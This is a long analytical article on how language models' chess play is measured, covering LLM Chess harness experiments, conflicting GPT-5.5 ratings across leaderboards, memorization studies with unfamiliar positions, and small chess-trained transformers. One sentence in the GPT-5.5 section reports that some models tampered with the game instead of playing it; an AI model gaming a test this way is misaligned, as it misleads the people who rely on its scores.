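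The ladder is also the better guide to models released since February. In mid-November 2026, Google models held the top five places among language models on *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, with each level of reasoning effort counted separately. Three of the five were versions of Gemini 4 Carbon. Google runs Game Arena, and its models' lead on a ladder with a different harness makes it less likely that Game Arena had favoured them.

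The poker results are harder to reconcile with the claim that games measure general problem-solving. Each model played about 180,000 hands, and pairs of models played every deal twice, swapping cards the second time, which removed much of the luck. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, first at chess, lost money. GPT-5.2 won the most, and Claude Opus 4.5, rated more than a thousand points below Gemini 3 Pro Preview at chess, made a steady profit. Poker requires a player to estimate hidden cards and adapt to an opponent's habits, so a different order is not surprising. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues conclude that strength is "not consistent across games". A model's chess ranking is good evidence of how well it plays chess under these settings, but it did not predict how well the model would play poker.

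## LLM Chess: games against a random mover, and GPT-5.5's conflicting ratings

Ranking language models against each other can't show whether all of them are weak, so Kolasani and colleagues started by testing them against the random mover. Most of the models they tested in 2025 could not reliably beat it. They then matched the strongest ones against a chess engine set to known levels, and have kept a public leaderboard since. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led that leaderboard in May 2026, but in November the same model at the same reasoning effort was barely above the random mover on the Lichess-anchored ladder.

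### Thirty games against random moves

Each model plays 30 games as Black. It can request the board and the legal moves but is never given the earlier moves. It loses the game if it makes three invalid attempts at one step. The game is a draw if neither side has won after 100 moves each.

A random mover is a very weak opponent. Stockfish beats it every time, in about 32 half-moves on average. When two random movers play each other, White wins only about one game in ten.

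| Models | Won | Drawn | Lost by checkmate | Lost by instruction error | Mean half-moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 reasoning models | 45.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% | 24.4% | 94 |
| 29 other models | 0.7% | 24.6% | 2.8% | 71.9% | 74 |
| o3, medium effort | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 23.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 60.0% | 88 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 3.3% | 90.0% | 6.7% | 0% | 195 |

The 29 models without written reasoning won about six of their roughly 870 games. Even this result overstates performance, because it excludes 35 other models that lost every game through invalid commands, illegal moves or endless requests for information.

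GPT-4o failed in a different way. It finished all 30 games but won only one. In a larger set of 71 games, 87 per cent reached the 100-turn limit. In those games, GPT-4o kept choosing legal moves from a list but never checkmated its opponent, which moved at random.

Reasoning models also make better individual moves than models without written reasoning. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without written reasoning, blundered on 31.3 per cent of its moves, while the reasoning model o4-mini blundered on 11.2 per cent at low effort and 4.2 per cent at medium. GPT-4.1 mini chose the engine's top move 4.1 per cent of the time, barely more often than a random mover would.

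### What an instruction error includes

The figure of 71.9 per cent covers illegal moves as well as failures to follow instructions. The harness counts an attempt as invalid if it can't find one of the three commands in the reply or if the command asks for an illegal move. Across 76 models, Kolasani and colleagues counted about 123 unusable commands and 75 illegal moves per 1,000 moves. Some models asked for an illegal move just after receiving the list of legal ones, which is hard to explain by ignorance of the rules.

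Invalid attempts can hide a model's chess ability. In one experiment, DeepSeek R1 and two copies of GPT-4.1 mini each proposed a reply, and another model from the GPT-4.1 family wrote the final one. R1 alone scored 32.3 per cent, counting a draw as half a win. The team scored 62.9 per cent, and none of its games ended because of invalid attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41.9 per cent alone and 78.9 per cent in the same kind of team.

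The skill in these teams most likely came from the reasoning models, since teams of only models without written reasoning followed the instructions reliably but won no games. The size of the gain is uncertain because Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53.0 per cent on its own in another set of 33 games.

### Changing the board, the list and the history

To find out how much the harness itself affected the scores, Kolasani and colleagues changed one part of it at a time. They used o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini, both at low effort, and had each play 30 games against the random mover in every version:

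| Version of the harness | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Board always in the prompt | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Legal moves always in the prompt | 68.3% | 93.3% |
| Both in the prompt, no command except to play a move | 71.7% | 96.7% |
| Board drawn with letters instead of chess symbols | 63.3% | 88.3% |
| FEN code instead of a drawn board | 63.3% | 95.0% |
| FEN code and no list of legal moves | 36.7% | 86.7% |
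| Earlier moves added | 75.0% | 76.7% |
| Earlier moves added, no command except to play a move | 66.7% | 95.0% |
| Model plays White | 78.3% | 83.3% |

A score from 30 games can be off by up to about 18 points in either direction, so most of the differences for Grok 3 Mini could be chance. The larger differences for o4-mini are less likely to be chance. Its score rose from 73.3 to 96.7 per cent when it received the same information, the board and the legal moves, without having to request it. The standard harness therefore tests both chess and the ability to manage a short exchange of commands.

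Changing the chess symbols to a FEN code improved o4-mini's score almost as much but barely changed Grok 3 Mini's, so the effect on one model can't be assumed to hold for the other.

In an appendix to the paper, which compares FEN versions with and without the list of legal moves, both models did worse without the list. Grok 3 Mini dropped by 27 points and o4-mini by 8, though the smaller drop could be chance. Grok 3 Mini apparently relied on the list much more. The main text reports that o4-mini improved without the list, from 73.3 to 86.7 per cent, but that comparison is misleading because the version without the list also replaced the drawn board with a FEN code.

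Adding the earlier moves reduced blunders from 9.1 to 3.5 per cent of moves for Grok 3 Mini and from 11.2 to 1.6 per cent for o4-mini, but o4-mini's score rose by only about three points. This may be because a player who avoids blunders still has to deliver checkmate to win. In 74 games with the standard harness, o4-mini drew more than half, and 18 per cent of the games ended in stalemate, where the side to move has no legal move but its king is not in check. Players usually learn early to avoid stalemate when they are winning.

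### More reasoning, or more copies

More reasoning raised scores against the random mover for every model tested at several levels:

| Model | Effort | Tokens per move | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | low | 670 | 56 | 37.5% |
| o3-mini | medium | 2,338 | 44 | 67.0% |
| o4-mini | low | 680 | 74 | 70.9% |
| o4-mini | medium | 2,156 | 159 | 84.3% |
| o4-mini | high | 5,695 | 38 | 96.1% |
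| o3 | low | 1,928 | 41 | 96.3% |
| o3 | medium | 5,040 | 48 | 100% |

The number of tokens a model writes per move only partly explains its score. At low effort, o3-mini and o4-mini wrote about the same number, but o4-mini's score was almost double o3-mini's. DeepSeek R1 wrote 4,585 tokens per move and scored lower than both.

Running several copies of a model in parallel did not help in the same way. In games against the engine's lowest level, several copies of o4-mini at low effort proposed moves and one at medium effort made the final choice. A team with three proposing copies did slightly better than o4-mini at medium effort alone, and a team with five did slightly worse. Each team played little more than 30 games, so both differences could be due to chance.

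### A graded engine and a rating of 758

By the end of this first stage, o3 at medium effort had won all 48 of its games, so the random mover could no longer measure it. The second stage used Dragon 1, an engine from the makers of Komodo, which has 25 levels of strength. Kolasani and colleagues estimate the Chess.com rating of each level as

rating = 125 × (level + 1)

Level 1 is therefore rated 250 and level 10 1375. The engine's makers estimated these ratings, so any errors in them carry over to every language model's rating.

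The strongest model in this stage, o3 at low effort, got a rating of 758. That is above the average Chess.com player's 611 but very far from the level of a master. The last column shows what the Elo formula predicts for a player of that rating who always has Black:

| Dragon level | Estimated rating | Score of o3 | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 81.8% | 94% |
| 2 | 375 | 72.7% | 88% |
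| 3 | 500 | 75.8% | 78% |
| 4 | 625 | 68.2% | 64% |
| 5 | 750 | 71.9% | 46% |
| 10 | 1375 | 3.0% | 2% |

The predictions are correct on average but fit the individual levels badly. The engine's estimated rating rises by 500 points from level 1 to level 5, but o3's score falls by only 10 points instead of the predicted 48. The same method would have rated o3 about 546 if it had played only level 1, and about 948 if it had played only level 5. With 32 or 33 games at each level, chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

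Either the engine's low levels differ less in strength than their labels indicate, or o3 spoils about the same share of its games against any opponent. In both cases, a model's rating can shift by several hundred points depending on which levels it faces.

At high effort, o4-mini reasoned for so long that it failed to reply within ten minutes in 6 of 33 games at level 1 and 8 of 30 at level 2. With a one-hour limit, it still timed out in 4 of 6 further games. Kolasani and colleagues write that a timeout against the engine counts as a loss, but their published scores cover only the 27 and 22 games that finished. Counting the timeouts as losses lowers o4-mini's score at level 1 from 61 to 50 per cent.

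### The correlation with LiveCodeBench

LLM Chess gives many models an exact score, so it can be used to check whether models that reason well elsewhere also play better chess. Kolasani and colleagues compared the models' chess ratings with their results on LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming test scored by the share of problems a model solves on its first attempt. The correlation was 0.686, where 1 means the scores lie exactly on a rising line and 0 means they have no linear relation.

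The correlation is positive but too uncertain to establish a relationship. The reported p-value is 0.0888, so if there were no relationship, a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, would occur by chance about 9 per cent of the time. Together, the correlation and the p-value imply that the comparison had only seven data points. By the usual approximation, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.95, which includes both no relationship and a nearly perfect one.

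The seven points also came from at most four models. Only eight configurations had faced Dragon: o3-mini and o4-mini at three levels of effort each, o3 at low effort, and Grok 3 Mini at high effort. So at least five of the seven points came from o3-mini and o4-mini. Extra reasoning tends to raise both programming and chess scores, so these two models could produce a positive correlation even if learning to program didn't improve a model's chess.

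The correlation is therefore mild evidence for the weak form of transfer, in which a model plays better when it reasons more. It provides very little evidence about the stronger claim that the models with the best reasoning scores will be the best at chess, because the sample contains too few separate models. To test whether programming skill itself transfers to chess, researchers would need to train a model further on programming, with no added chess, and compare its play before and after.

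Kolasani and colleagues put more weight on the difference in level. OpenAI's o1 reached the 89th percentile on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, while the best chess result in their study was close to that of an average online player. The two results come from different models and compare them with different groups of people. Codeforces users have chosen to enter programming contests, whereas Chess.com's average includes many casual players, so the contrast is probably larger than the percentiles suggest.

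### GPT-5.5 in three tables

The best ratings on the LLM Chess leaderboard doubled within months of the paper. According to Doroshenko's *AI Benchmark Digest*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took the lead in April 2026 with 1511, far ahead of GPT-5 at medium effort with 1087. By 27 May, the digest listed GPT-5.5 at medium effort first with 1532. That 21-point lead is small compared with the uncertainty, which is about 118 points in either direction even after 33 games against a perfectly matched opponent.

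Two months later, GPT-5.5 was rated 1119 on another site, ChessBench.ai, second to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. These figures come from *ChessBench* (2026), a summary of the site's tables that Anthropic's Claude wrote in July. In mid-November, GPT-5.5 at medium effort was rated 464 on the Lichess-anchored ladder, with an interval of 348 to 580, after 17 wins, 8 draws and 16 losses.

| Model | LLM Chess leaderboard | ChessBench.ai | Lichess-anchored ladder |
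|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1532 (medium) | 1119 | 464 (medium) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1511 | 1149 | 2037 (medium) |
| GPT-5 | 1087 (medium) | – | 1085 (medium) |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 1029 | 1148 (high) |

From the LLM Chess leaderboard to the ladder, GPT-5.5 drops 1,068 points, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gains 526, and GPT-5 barely changes. The three tables use different rating pools, so their numbers shouldn't be expected to match. But differences between pools can't explain this pattern, because a higher starting point on one scale would shift every model's rating in the same direction. Converting the Chess.com scale to the Lichess scale would widen GPT-5.5's gap, since players around this level are rated a couple of hundred points higher on Lichess.

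The random mover provides another check because it is rated on both scales, at −122 in the LLM Chess paper and 400 on the ladder. By the Elo formula, a model rated 1,654 points above it would drop about one point in 14,000 games. On the ladder, GPT-5.5 is only 64 points above it, which predicts an average of 0.59 points per game. The tables therefore imply different levels of play by GPT-5.5 under their respective conditions, not just different rating scales.

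LLM Chess lists the legal moves and allows two retries, while the ladder provides no list and allows one retry. Only the ladder gives the model the game so far and its own earlier reasoning.

LLM Chess also differs in its opponents, using only the random mover and Dragon, while the ladder includes other language models and networks that imitate people. In *Can LLMs Play Chess?*, Saplin describes the ratings on the LLM Chess leaderboard as extrapolations from games against Dragon. Kolasani and colleagues explain on the leaderboard that the calculation now also includes games against the random mover if a model has played both opponents.

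The mix of opponents matters because games against the random mover and games against Dragon can give different ratings. At low effort, o3 scored 96.3 per cent against the random mover, which on its own would give it a rating of about 479, while its games with Dragon gave 758. The 1532 rating for GPT-5.5 lies between Dragon's levels 11 and 12. It is more reliable if GPT-5.5 played opponents near that strength than if the rating came from results against much weaker ones.

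### What illegal moves cost under different rules

The treatment of illegal moves is the easiest difference to calculate. Suppose 97 per cent of a model's attempts are legal and each attempt is independent of the others. Its chance of getting through 40 moves without an illegal attempt is

0.97^40 ≈ 0.30

With one retry, it forfeits only if it fails twice on the same move, which happens with a probability of 0.03² = 0.0009. Its chance of avoiding a forfeit for 40 moves is then

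(1 − 0.0009)^40 ≈ 0.96

Allowing a third attempt raises it to 99.9 per cent. The same calculation for other legal-move rates gives:

| Legal-move rate | No retry | One retry | Two retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 67% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 97% | 30% | 96% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 1.5% | 67% | 96% |
| 83.5% | under 0.1% | 33% | 84% |

A strict rule produces large differences between models that would look similar under a lenient one. The second retry hardly matters at 97 per cent, but it saves about half of all games at 83.5 per cent, GPT-4o's rate on the ladder.

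In practice, a model's errors are rarely independent. A model that tries to move a blocked bishop may well try the same move again on the retry. On the ladder, 99.6 per cent of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct's first attempts are legal. If its errors were independent, it would forfeit about one 40-move game in 1,600. In April 2026 it lost a game to Maia-1900 after just two illegal attempts, both on its 37th move. This is only one game, but it shows how a retry can fail to help when the model has misread the position.

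At medium effort, GPT-5.5 has a legal-move rate of 97.6 per cent on the ladder. If its errors were independent, it would forfeit about 2 per cent of 40-move games, or roughly one of its 41 games. If it always repeated its mistake, it would forfeit about 62 per cent, which is more than the 39 per cent of games it lost. The true share lies between these figures, and forfeits can't fully explain a rating so close to the random mover's unless they account for most of the 16 losses.

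### Coherence on ChessBench.ai

ChessBench.ai measures legality with a single score called coherence. *ChessBench* defines it as the share of moves that are legal multiplied by the share of games a model completes without an illegal move. GPT-5.4 has the highest score, 0.915, followed by GPT-5.5 with 0.890 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 0.810.

Neither share can exceed 1, so each is at least as large as their product. At least 89 per cent of GPT-5.5's games were therefore free of illegal moves, and at most 11 per cent ended in a forfeit. The same reasoning gives an upper limit of 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 19 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, though the actual forfeit rates could be lower for all three models.

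If errors were independent, the ladder's legal-move rate of 97.6 per cent would leave only about 38 per cent of 40-move games free of illegal moves, compared with 89 per cent on ChessBench.ai. Unless the ChessBench.ai games were extremely short, GPT-5.5 must have made illegal moves much less often there than on the ladder. The retry rules cannot explain the difference, because both figures count illegal attempts before any forfeit. It may come from what the model is shown or how much it is allowed to reason.

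Claude's summary instead says that models get novice-level ratings because they lose track of the board, make illegal moves and forfeit games. The site's own figures do not support the link between forfeits and low ratings very well. GPT-5.4 has the best coherence but only the fourth-highest rating, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has the highest rating despite lower coherence.

The possible effect of forfeits is also fairly small. Suppose GPT-5.5 averages half a point against opponents of its own strength and forfeits 11 per cent of its games. Turning every forfeit into a win would raise its average to 0.61, which would add about 78 points to its rating and bring it to about 1200, still far below master level. Illegal moves therefore can't explain all of its weak play. Poor board tracking could do more harm than the forfeits alone, though, because a model that loses track of the board may also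 choose worse legal moves.

### What explains GPT-5.5's gap

For weak models, the list of legal moves and the extra attempts explain most of the disagreement between LLM Chess and the ladder. Both tested the GPT-4o version of 20 November 2024. GPT-4o had access to the list on LLM Chess, where it scored 47.9 per cent against the random mover and never lost through an invalid attempt in 71 games. It had to work out the legal moves itself on the ladder, where its rating of −53 implies a score of about 7 per cent against the same opponent. Nearly nine in ten of its LLM Chess games ran to the move limit, but none of its 211 ladder games ended in a draw.

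The explanation is less complete for GPT-5.5, which plays illegal moves much less often than GPT-4o. A list of legal moves might also help it notice captures it would otherwise miss, or rule out an impossible move before it plans further moves around it. Grok 3 Mini played much worse without the list, which makes such an effect plausible, but no comparable experiment with GPT-5.5 separates the list's effect from those of the other differences.

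The ladder also passes the model's earlier reasoning back to it, which might matter. If GPT-5.5 misplaced a piece in its reasoning, it could carry the mistake into later turns, whereas LLM Chess doesn't pass earlier reasoning back. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's results show that the ladder's format does not harm every model, so the problem would have to be particular to GPT-5.5 or to how the ladder's software handles it.

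GPT-5.5's ladder ratings at other levels of effort make a simple shortage of reasoning unlikely:

| Reasoning effort | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Legal-move rate | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 103 | −90 to 295 | 20 | 93.1% | $0.06 |
| low | 523 | 414–631 | 47 | 98.0% | at least $0.50 |
| medium | 464 | 348–580 | 41 | 97.6% | at least $0.79 |
| high | 378 | 258–498 | 38 | 97.2% | at least $1.06 |
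| extra high | 501 | 359–643 | 55 | 96.8% | at least $4.20 |

Turning reasoning on raises the rating by about 400 points, but further effort brings no measurable gain, even at more than eight times the recorded cost. By contrast, o4-mini improved steadily against the random mover with more effort. About 180 games across four levels give similar results, so the low rating at medium effort did not come from one unlucky set of games.

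A rating also depends on what the harness counts as a win. Some models have tampered with the game instead of playing it, so a recorded win may not reflect chess skill.

The most direct way to explain GPT-5.5's conflicting ratings would be to have it play the same opponents at the same effort in both harnesses, then add the list of legal moves to the ladder's prompt and remove the earlier reasoning, one change at a time. If adding the list alone closed most of the gap between the ratings, the 1532 rating would mainly measure how well GPT-5.5 chooses among moves that another program has already checked for legality.

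## Familiar and unfamiliar positions: the same rules, different results

A model's play can vary greatly from one position to another, even when the harness stays the same. GPT-5 at moderate reasoning effort never proposed an illegal move in 500 common opening positions, but it proposed one about one time in eight in 500 positions with the pieces scattered at random.

In *Trapped in the Past?*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) designed this comparison to find out how much language models remember good chess moves and how much they work them out. They first described the difference using the psychological terms crystallized intelligence (using what one has already learned) and fluid intelligence (solving new problems). The latest version of the study, whose new title begins *Disentangling generalization and memorization*, adds Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6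 to the original OpenAI models.

### Three sets of 500 positions

A direct test of memory would require knowing what a model read in training, and AI companies rarely publish that. Pleiss and colleagues get around the problem with a property of chess. Only about 400 positions are possible after each side's first move, but by move 40 there are more than 10^120 possible games. People also play the same openings again and again. An early position can therefore appear in thousands of recorded games, while a typical position from the middle of a game appears in none. The researchers don't have to establish whether a model has seen a particular position. They only need sets of positions that differ greatly in how likely this is:

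- **Common openings.** A program searched outward from the starting position and kept the first 500 positions that occur in at least 1,000 games in the Lichess Masters database. The database holds more than 2.7 million games by players rated 2200 or higher.
- **Random play.** Each side made ten random legal moves from the start, and the researchers discarded any position that appears in the database. Most pieces and pawns are still near their usual squares.
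- **Scattered pieces.** A program put the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. It rejected positions that broke the rules, that were already checkmate or stalemate, or that appear in the Lichess database.

Some positions may be in the wrong set, since a model's training data may include a few of the scattered positions and lack a few of the common ones. Such errors would make the results for the sets more alike, so the true effect of familiarity should be at least as large as the measured one, provided that training on a position doesn't make a model play it worse.

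The model receives each position as a FEN code and must reply with one move and a reason of at most three sentences. It gets no list of legal moves and no second try. Stockfish then measures the move's centipawn loss. An illegal move counts as 1,000 centipawns, the same as a loss by checkmate. For comparison, Pleiss and colleagues also tested a program that moves at random and Leela Chess Zero, an engine whose neural network learned by playing against itself. Leela had two seconds for each position.

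### Losses and illegal moves

Pleiss and colleagues asked for each move in both standard and UCI notation. Using the UCI moves, the OpenAI models had these results:

| Model | Positions | Illegal moves | Mean loss, all moves | Mean loss, legal moves only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | common openings | 62.8% | 648 | 54 |
| | random play | 82.4% | 893 | 394 |
| | scattered pieces | 95.8% | 989 | 749 |
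| GPT-4o | common openings | 14.4% | 175 | 36 |
| | random play | 28.0% | 514 | 325 |
| | scattered pieces | 67.6% | 849 | 535 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | common openings | 3.0% | 56 | 26 |
| | random play | 21.0% | 441 | 292 |
| | scattered pieces | 65.0% | 838 | 537 |
| GPT-5, moderate effort | common openings | 0% | 9 | 9 |
| | random play | 0% | 70 | 70 |
| | scattered pieces | 12.4% | 287 | 186 |

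Claude Opus 4.6 made illegal moves in 2.2 per cent of common openings, 17.0 per cent of random-play positions and 72.0 per cent of scattered positions. Gemini 3 Flash also made more illegal moves in unfamiliar positions. In scattered positions where its king was in check, Gemini did no better than GPT-5 at moderate effort, which failed 21.9 per cent of the time.

The study defines a generalization gap as the mean loss in unfamiliar positions minus the mean loss in familiar ones. For GPT-5, the gap between scattered pieces and common openings is 782 centipawns at minimal effort and 278 at moderate effort. The gap is meaningful only if a model plays reasonably well in familiar positions. GPT-3.5 has a smaller gap than GPT-5 at minimal effort, 341 centipawns, because it also plays openings badly.

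When illegal moves count, the random mover beats nearly all the models that answer without much reasoning. In the study's first version, the exception was GPT-5 in common openings. This comparison is unfair to the models, because the random mover never incurs the 1,000-point penalty for an illegal move. With illegal moves left out, GPT-5 at minimal effort lost about a quarter as much as the random mover in common openings, but it had no advantage in scattered positions.

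In one published example with scattered pieces, White is in check and should move the king to b6, after which Black can't stop a white pawn from promoting. Leela found this move. GPT-5 at minimal effort overlooked the check and proposed an illegal knight move. At moderate effort it noticed the check but captured a piece with the knight, which let Black stop the pawn and worsened White's position by 992 centipawns. The random mover chose the same capture.

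### Why illegal moves are the stronger evidence

Good moves may be harder for anyone to find in a strange position. Strong human players rely on familiar arrangements of pieces, most of which are missing when the pieces are scattered. Pleiss and colleagues did not test people on their positions, and they accept that the rise in centipawn loss could partly reflect greater difficulty.

They put more weight on illegal moves because the rules are identical in every position. Checking whether a move is legal takes a limited number of steps and no judgement, so someone who knows the rules should be slower in an unfamiliar position but should not break the rules more often. They cite an experiment by Reingold and Sheridan in which novices and experts had to detect a double check, an attack on the king by two pieces at once. When the researchers replaced the usual piece symbols with letters, both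 groups became slower, but their error rates stayed below 1 per cent. That task was much simpler than choosing a move on a full board.

The rules are the same in all three sets of positions, but they restrict the player more in some than in others. The side to move is in check in 54 per cent of the scattered positions, compared with 0.4 per cent of the common openings and 3.4 per cent of the random-play positions. A player in check must get out of it immediately, so most ordinary moves are illegal. A model that always ignored checks would therefore seem almost perfect in the openings but often choose illegal moves in the scattered positions, even if its understanding of the rules were equally poor in both.

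In the scattered set, 57 to 97 per cent of each model's illegal moves came when it was in check, depending on the model. GPT-5 at moderate effort had the highest share. Its illegal-move rate was 21.9 per cent when it was in check and about 1 per cent when it was not. With time to reason, it could apply nearly all the rules to boards that were probably unlike any it had seen.

The models that answered quickly have trouble with more than checks. When positions with a check are excluded, GPT-4o's illegal-move rate still rises from 32.7 per cent after random play to 51.7 per cent with scattered pieces. GPT-5 at minimal effort made seven times as many illegal moves after random play as in common openings, although checks are rare in both sets. Moves recalled from well-known openings are automatically legal, which probably hides much of this weakness early in a game.

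### The penalty, the token limit and the amount of reasoning

The 1,000-centipawn penalty inflates the losses. It accounts for 650 of the 838 centipawns that GPT-5 lost on average at minimal effort with scattered pieces. Pleiss and colleagues address this by also reporting the loss for legal moves alone, which rises from set to set for every OpenAI model. That average excludes the positions where the model couldn't find a legal move, which were probably hard, so it may understate the decline.

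Pleiss and colleagues also show that the notation of the answer makes little difference, since the pattern is the same whether the model answers in standard or UCI notation. But they did not test another way of describing the board, so the notation of the question may still matter. A common FEN code may split into familiar fragments, and an unusual one into fragments the model has rarely seen together. The researchers argue that a model with good general reasoning should cope with this.

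Anthropic's interface requires a maximum length for each answer, which the researchers set at 1,024 tokens. Claude reached this limit in 200 of the 500 scattered positions because it began reasoning in ordinary text instead of giving the required short answer. Excluding the truncated answers lowers its illegal-move rate in these positions from 72.0 to 54.3 per cent, still far above its rate in the other sets.

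The low reasoning effort used to compare different companies' models is harder to excuse. Claude's complete answers with a legal move had a median length of only 119 tokens. GPT-5's illegal-move rate with scattered pieces fell from 65.0 to 12.4 per cent when it could reason more. Claude and Gemini might improve just as much, so their results are weak evidence of how well they can do with more reasoning.

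### How much each token of reasoning helps

At moderate effort, GPT-5 wrote an average of 3,426 tokens for a common opening, 11,800 for a random-play position and 16,953 for a scattered one. The study's first version divides the improvement in each set by the number of tokens. Its figures correspond to

gain per token = (loss at minimal effort / loss at moderate effort − 1) / tokens

The gain per 1,000 tokens is 99 per cent in common openings, 49 per cent after random play and 11 per cent with scattered pieces. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that written reasoning mostly helps a model use what it has already learned, and helps less with solving new problems.

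This conclusion depends on measuring the improvement as a ratio. If the loss falls from 56 to 9 centipawns, the ratio is large, but the reduction is only 47 centipawns. The table above implies that GPT-5 reduced its loss by about 13 centipawns per 1,000 tokens in common openings, 31 after random play and 33 with scattered pieces. By this measure, reasoning helped more in unfamiliar positions. Both calculations are valid, but because they point in opposite directions, the finding is weak evidence that reasoning is a form of recall.

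The first version also projected that progress on unfamiliar positions would nearly stop within two generations of models, based on the small improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort. With scattered pieces, the mean loss fell only from 849 to 838 centipawns. Letting GPT-5 reason more then reduced it to 287, a larger improvement that the projection did not take into account.

### The same position turned around

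If two positions are the same chess problem, neither can be harder than the other. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used this idea to test six models on 500 pairs of positions without pawns. In each pair, one board is the other turned by 180 degrees, so that a piece on a1 moves to h8. Pawns can move in only one direction, but without them, and without castling, turning the board doesn't affect who is winning. It does reverse the piece section of the FEN code, as in this simple example with two kings and a rook:

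```
Original   4k3/8/8/8/8/8/8/R3K3
Rotated    3K3R/8/8/8/8/8/8/3k4
```

Hu and colleagues asked each model to evaluate both positions in centipawns and counted a pair as consistent if the two evaluations were within 300 of each other. The share of consistent pairs ranged from 1.6 per cent for DeepSeek Chat to 10.6 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast.

The models' explanations suggest that they often misread the board. They were told to return no evaluation if a position was illegal. Together, the six models returned none for 355 of the 3,000 original positions and 1,367 of the 3,000 rotated ones. In those 1,367 answers, the models called the position illegal or impossible 1,324 times and said that a side had more than one king 818 times. Every position was in fact legal and had one king of each colour. In most of the rotated positions White's king stands on the seventh or eighth row, where Black's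 pieces usually are, which may have confused the models.

The test has weaknesses. Hu and colleagues made the positions by playing random moves and then removing the pawns, so even the originals look odd. In 223 pairs, castling was possible in the original but not in the rotated version, although Stockfish rated the two positions nearly equal in every pair. Five of the six models answered without written reasoning. The sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did reason, but was consistent on only 3.6 per cent of its pairs.

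The average errors can mislead because they cover different numbers of pairs. GPT-5.1's two evaluations differed by 2,531 centipawns on average, by far the largest figure, across the 366 pairs in which it gave both positions ordinary scores. DeepSeek Chat's average of 997 covers only 32 pairs, because in the others it claimed a forced mate or gave no evaluation for at least one position.

Smaller changes to the text reduced consistency less. A left-right mirror image keeps the rows in their usual order, and between 27 and 76 per cent of mirrored pairs were consistent. When Hu and colleagues replaced the FEN code with a list of pieces in plain English, 54 to 97 per cent of pairs were consistent. GPT-5.1 was consistent in 97.4 per cent of the pairs with a plain description, 73.2 per cent of the mirrored pairs and 2.8 per cent of the rotated ones. The plain descriptions covered only early positions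 from ordinary games, so they don't show whether unusual FEN codes caused the illegal moves in the scattered positions.

### The same position under a different rule

Researchers can also keep the position and change the rules. In atomic chess, a capture also removes neighbouring pieces. In *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti explained this rule to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and tested them on 200 positions where the best move in standard chess is a severe blunder in atomic chess.

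In the same positions, the models lost 2.1 to 4.6 times as much of their winning chances under the atomic rule as under the standard rules. More reasoning reduced the difference but didn't remove it. In some of the written reasoning, a model correctly worked out that a move would fail because of the explosion and then played it anyway.

These ratios overstate how much worse the models play atomic chess in general, because Co and Konuganti chose positions where habits from standard chess fail. The effect was hidden in an unfiltered set. They call this "policy-level memorization", meaning that a habit learned from standard chess persists under new rules. Their companion abstract, *Atomic Chess Reveals Compositional Reasoning Failures in LLMs*, gives the milder reading that the models can partly use the new rule but often fail to apply it when they choose a move. This reading fits better, since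 a model that relied on habit alone would never have found the problem with its move.

### KinGPT and the limits of puzzle scores

Some developers have trained language models specially on chess and treated high puzzle scores as a sign that the models understand the game. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, tested this claim by building a much smaller rival. KinGPT has 25 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and its training data contained only positions and their best moves. Tang made three versions and compared them with larger models on 300 checkmate puzzles, which contain 600 positions:

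| Model | Parameters | Chess training | Best move found | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KinGPT-Woodpecker | 25 million | 13.3 million puzzle positions | 81.7% | 98.5% |
| KinGPT-Beaver | 25 million | 54,681 positions from engine games | 2.2% | 28.3% |
| KinGPT-Chimera | 25 million | both sets | 84.6% | 99.5% |
| ChessGPT-Base | 3 billion | games, puzzles and writing about chess | 27.9% | 83.7% |
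| RedPajama | 3 billion | no special training | 1.2% | 19.3% |

Chimera also found the first move in 70.3 per cent of puzzles from 20 categories, compared with 53.6 per cent for C1-4B, a chess-trained model with four billion parameters. The two models attempted different puzzles from the same categories, so the comparison is approximate.

Tang concludes that pattern matching explains most of the high puzzle scores. But Tang removed every test position from KinGPT's training data, so the model did not simply look up the answers. What it learned from 13 million puzzles worked on new puzzles of the same kind, which is a narrow form of generalisation. Tang says that KinGPT can only do puzzles, but the reported tests don't include any whole games.

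Beaver was trained on game positions and failed at puzzles, even though both tasks require finding the best move. The cause may have been too little data rather than the wrong kind, because Beaver had about 1/244 as many training positions as Woodpecker, with each position repeated thousands of times. Tang could tell which explanation is right only by training another version on millions of game positions.

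Telling the models how close a position was to checkmate had inconsistent effects. ChessGPT's developers reported that the model's accuracy rose from 26.5 to 71.4 per cent with this hint. In Tang's test the same kind of hint raised it only from 27.9 to 30.5 per cent, though Tang's puzzles included longer checkmates. The hint raised the legal-move rate of OpenLLaMA, another general model, from 5.5 to 20.0 per cent but lowered RedPajama's from 19.3 to 3.1 per cent.

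### A small transformer that keeps to the rules

Researchers who train their own model can be certain what it has not seen. For *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on about 525 million positions, each labeled with Stockfish's preferred move. Today's language models are also transformers, but this one reads only a FEN code and produces only a move. The software does not restrict it to legal moves.

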